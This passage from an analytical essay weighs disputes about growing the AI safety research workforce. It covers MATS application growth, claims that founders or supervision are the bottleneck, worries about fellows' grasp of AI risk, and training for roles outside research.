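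The argument starts from three growth rates. Applications from mentors to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd would like the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years. At the current rate it would grow by

1.25⁸ ≈ 6.

To reach the lower goal of tenfold growth in eight years, the number of working researchers would have to grow about 33% a year (10^(1/8) ≈ 1.33), which is not far from the present trend. The higher goal of hundredfold growth would require about 78% a year (100^(1/8) ≈ 1.78), almost as fast as applications are growing.

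The growth rates don't establish Kidd's conclusion that a shortage of founders and training programs is the main constraint. Applications can rise because the same people apply more often, and a shortage of jobs or supervisors would produce the same gap. The employers MATS interviewed mostly blamed a lack of supervision.

New organizations can still help by creating jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist. But if an experienced researcher leaves a team of five to found an organization that hires five people, the field gains five supervised jobs only if somebody else can lead the old team. Kidd's argument therefore holds only if enough other people can lead teams, or if the new organizations don't depend on senior researchers. Kidd thinks such organizations exist in advocacy, product development and field-building.

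Neel Nanda was more cautious, because founders constantly have to make hard judgments without a mentor and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that people learn founding by doing it, and recalled recruiting Nanda as a mentor when Nanda had little mentoring experience. That decision turned out very well, but it is a single example and doesn't show how many similar decisions failed.

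The interviews support part of Kidd's case, because employers wanted more Amplifiers and expected to value Connectors more, and both types have skills that founders need. But MATS's own view as a field-builder is that people who set new research agendas may be worth more than people who join existing ones. The employers mostly wanted Iterators, and some warned that growing too quickly could overwhelm their staff. On a profile page, Kidd also blames the shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers for how elite the programs and the job market have become. More founders would change that only if their organizations could take on people who need supervision.

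Other commenters accepted that founders multiply effort but doubted that the effort would go to the right kind of work. They argued that a normal startup learns from its customers whether its product is good, while an AI safety nonprofit hears mostly from funders, AI companies and its peers in the Bay Area, so it may drift toward work the companies want. One asked why scarce charitable money should make recruitment easier for very rich companies. Kidd replied that MATS picks some mentors for diversity of views and makes people declare conflicts of interest.

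Someone who had helped recruit people through AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020 said the clearest effect was on one participant, who was at first uninterested in AI safety, became persuaded, and then took a job making AI more capable at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni do such work at the leading companies, while about 22% do safety work at for-profit companies. Whether the 22% count as a success depends on how much good one thinks safety teams at those companies do, which can't be determined from the employer interviews.

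### What fellows understand about the risks

Kidd's plan for growth depends on programs being able to reject unsuitable people. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thinks this gets harder as a field grows. In his view, more people learn what a program rewards and present themselves to match, and some rejected applicants press for lower standards. Habryka said the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts, and that by the end of the program half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

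Kidd called the claim about half the fellows incorrect and pointed to lower acceptance rates and better technical results. Habryka replied that a falling acceptance rate is what one would expect if more people were trying to game the process. He is right, because the rate falls whenever applications grow faster than places, whether or not the people admitted are better. MATS's mentor ratings have stayed steady, which supports neither position, and they may not measure the understanding Habryka cares about.

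The most useful account came from someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth rounds of MATS and thought quality had declined slightly. This participant said the fourth round had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. In the eighth, some fellows seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. Habryka's figure of half therefore looks too high, though this account supports the weaker complaint.

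Kidd agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and thought this was good because most mentors want people who can do research. MATS had tried strategy workshops repeatedly, but few fellows were interested. A MATS mentor in the same discussion worried more about shallow research than about fellows' beliefs. Fellows need a visible result for their careers, even when a mentor would prefer them to spend three months thinking. The mentor had started choosing people who would be comfortable finishing with little to show.

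The critics' argument holds only if growth brings in more applicants with little interest in the risks and programs can't or don't screen them out. Employers gave MATS no evidence for the first condition. They did recommend that fellows learn more about which dangers are plausible and which research addresses them, so they seem to see some gap in understanding. Employers' current preference for Iterators also helps explain why programs haven't tried harder to close that gap.

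### Training people who aren't researchers

Christopher Clay, who compiled the LinkedIn records of 647 fellows, argues that the field has plenty of routes for aspiring researchers but very few for anyone else. After finishing a selective fellowship for pre-university students, Clay spent six months applying to other fellowships without success. Clay later spoke to leaders in the field, who broadly agreed that research wasn't its most neglected kind of work.

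Clay thinks the programs select people for the wrong skill. If a fellowship admits only the top 5% of researchers, and some of them later work in policy, those people may be using their second-best ability. Someone just below the research cutoff might have been in the top 1% at government work. But if good researchers also tend to be good at the other jobs, selecting for research wastes less talent than Clay fears.

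As evidence, Clay cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of AI safety's early staff. The leaders most wanted to recruit people skilled in leadership, policy and the media. A hiring manager objected that many people were already working on policy training, and that nobody really knew how to teach leadership and strategy.

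The hiring manager also disagreed with Clay about a hypothetical choice between a MATS alum who had become a research manager and a business graduate who had managed people at a technology company. The hiring manager would choose the alum, arguing that a researcher could learn to manage but the business graduate could not learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed from experience. Their argument is strongest for people who lead research teams and weaker for research managers at fellowships, who leave the technical direction to mentors.

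Clay is right about programs only if there are jobs outside research that stay empty because nobody has trained people for them. The interviews give clearer evidence that such jobs stay empty than that a lack of training is the cause. MATS heard of growing demand for Amplifiers, and Zurek found that operations and field-building jobs were hard to fill even when hundreds applied. A few months of training could help if applicants mainly lack knowledge of AI safety. It would help much less if employers want someone who has already run a department, and Zurek found that senior operations staff were especially scarce.

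Policy employers wanted fellows to work inside congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, because much of what fellows need to know isn't written down. Such a program would be quite different from ERA or Pivotal, where governance fellows usually write about policy. Placements in operations may be harder to arrange. One reader proposed a shared hiring round that would send beginners to several organizations, but noted that bad operations work can damage an organization, while a weak research project mostly wastes the mentor's time.

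### How far interviews and opinions can settle the dispute

Interviews are the best available evidence of why employers reject people, because alumni records and application counts don't include the reasons. But employers describing how they hire may leave out what they do in practice. An employer that says it values research taste could list its last ten hires, how it first heard of each, and how much supervision each needed in the first year. Lists from ten employers would be firmer evidence on the supervision bottleneck than another round of general questions.

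The participants' firsthand observations deserve more weight than their forecasts. Räuker and Kidd help run programs, and Nanda mentors in one, so they know a lot about the people who apply, but they also have reasons to favor certain kinds of growth. None of them can observe what would have happened to a fellow without the program, or how the money would otherwise have been spent. Even if experienced people agreed that the field needs more programs, that would not show whether the next grant should go to a new one or to MATS.

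Some of the disagreements would be easy to test. A new program could ask its applicants whether they had considered MATS or Astra, which would show whether it was reaching the people Räuker has in mind. The participant from two MATS rounds suggested asking people basic questions about AI risk without internet access. Asking the same questions at the start and end of a cohort would test Habryka's complaint. Habryka also offered Kidd a bet on how a list of recently founded organizations would turn out, with a small panel judging them after five years.
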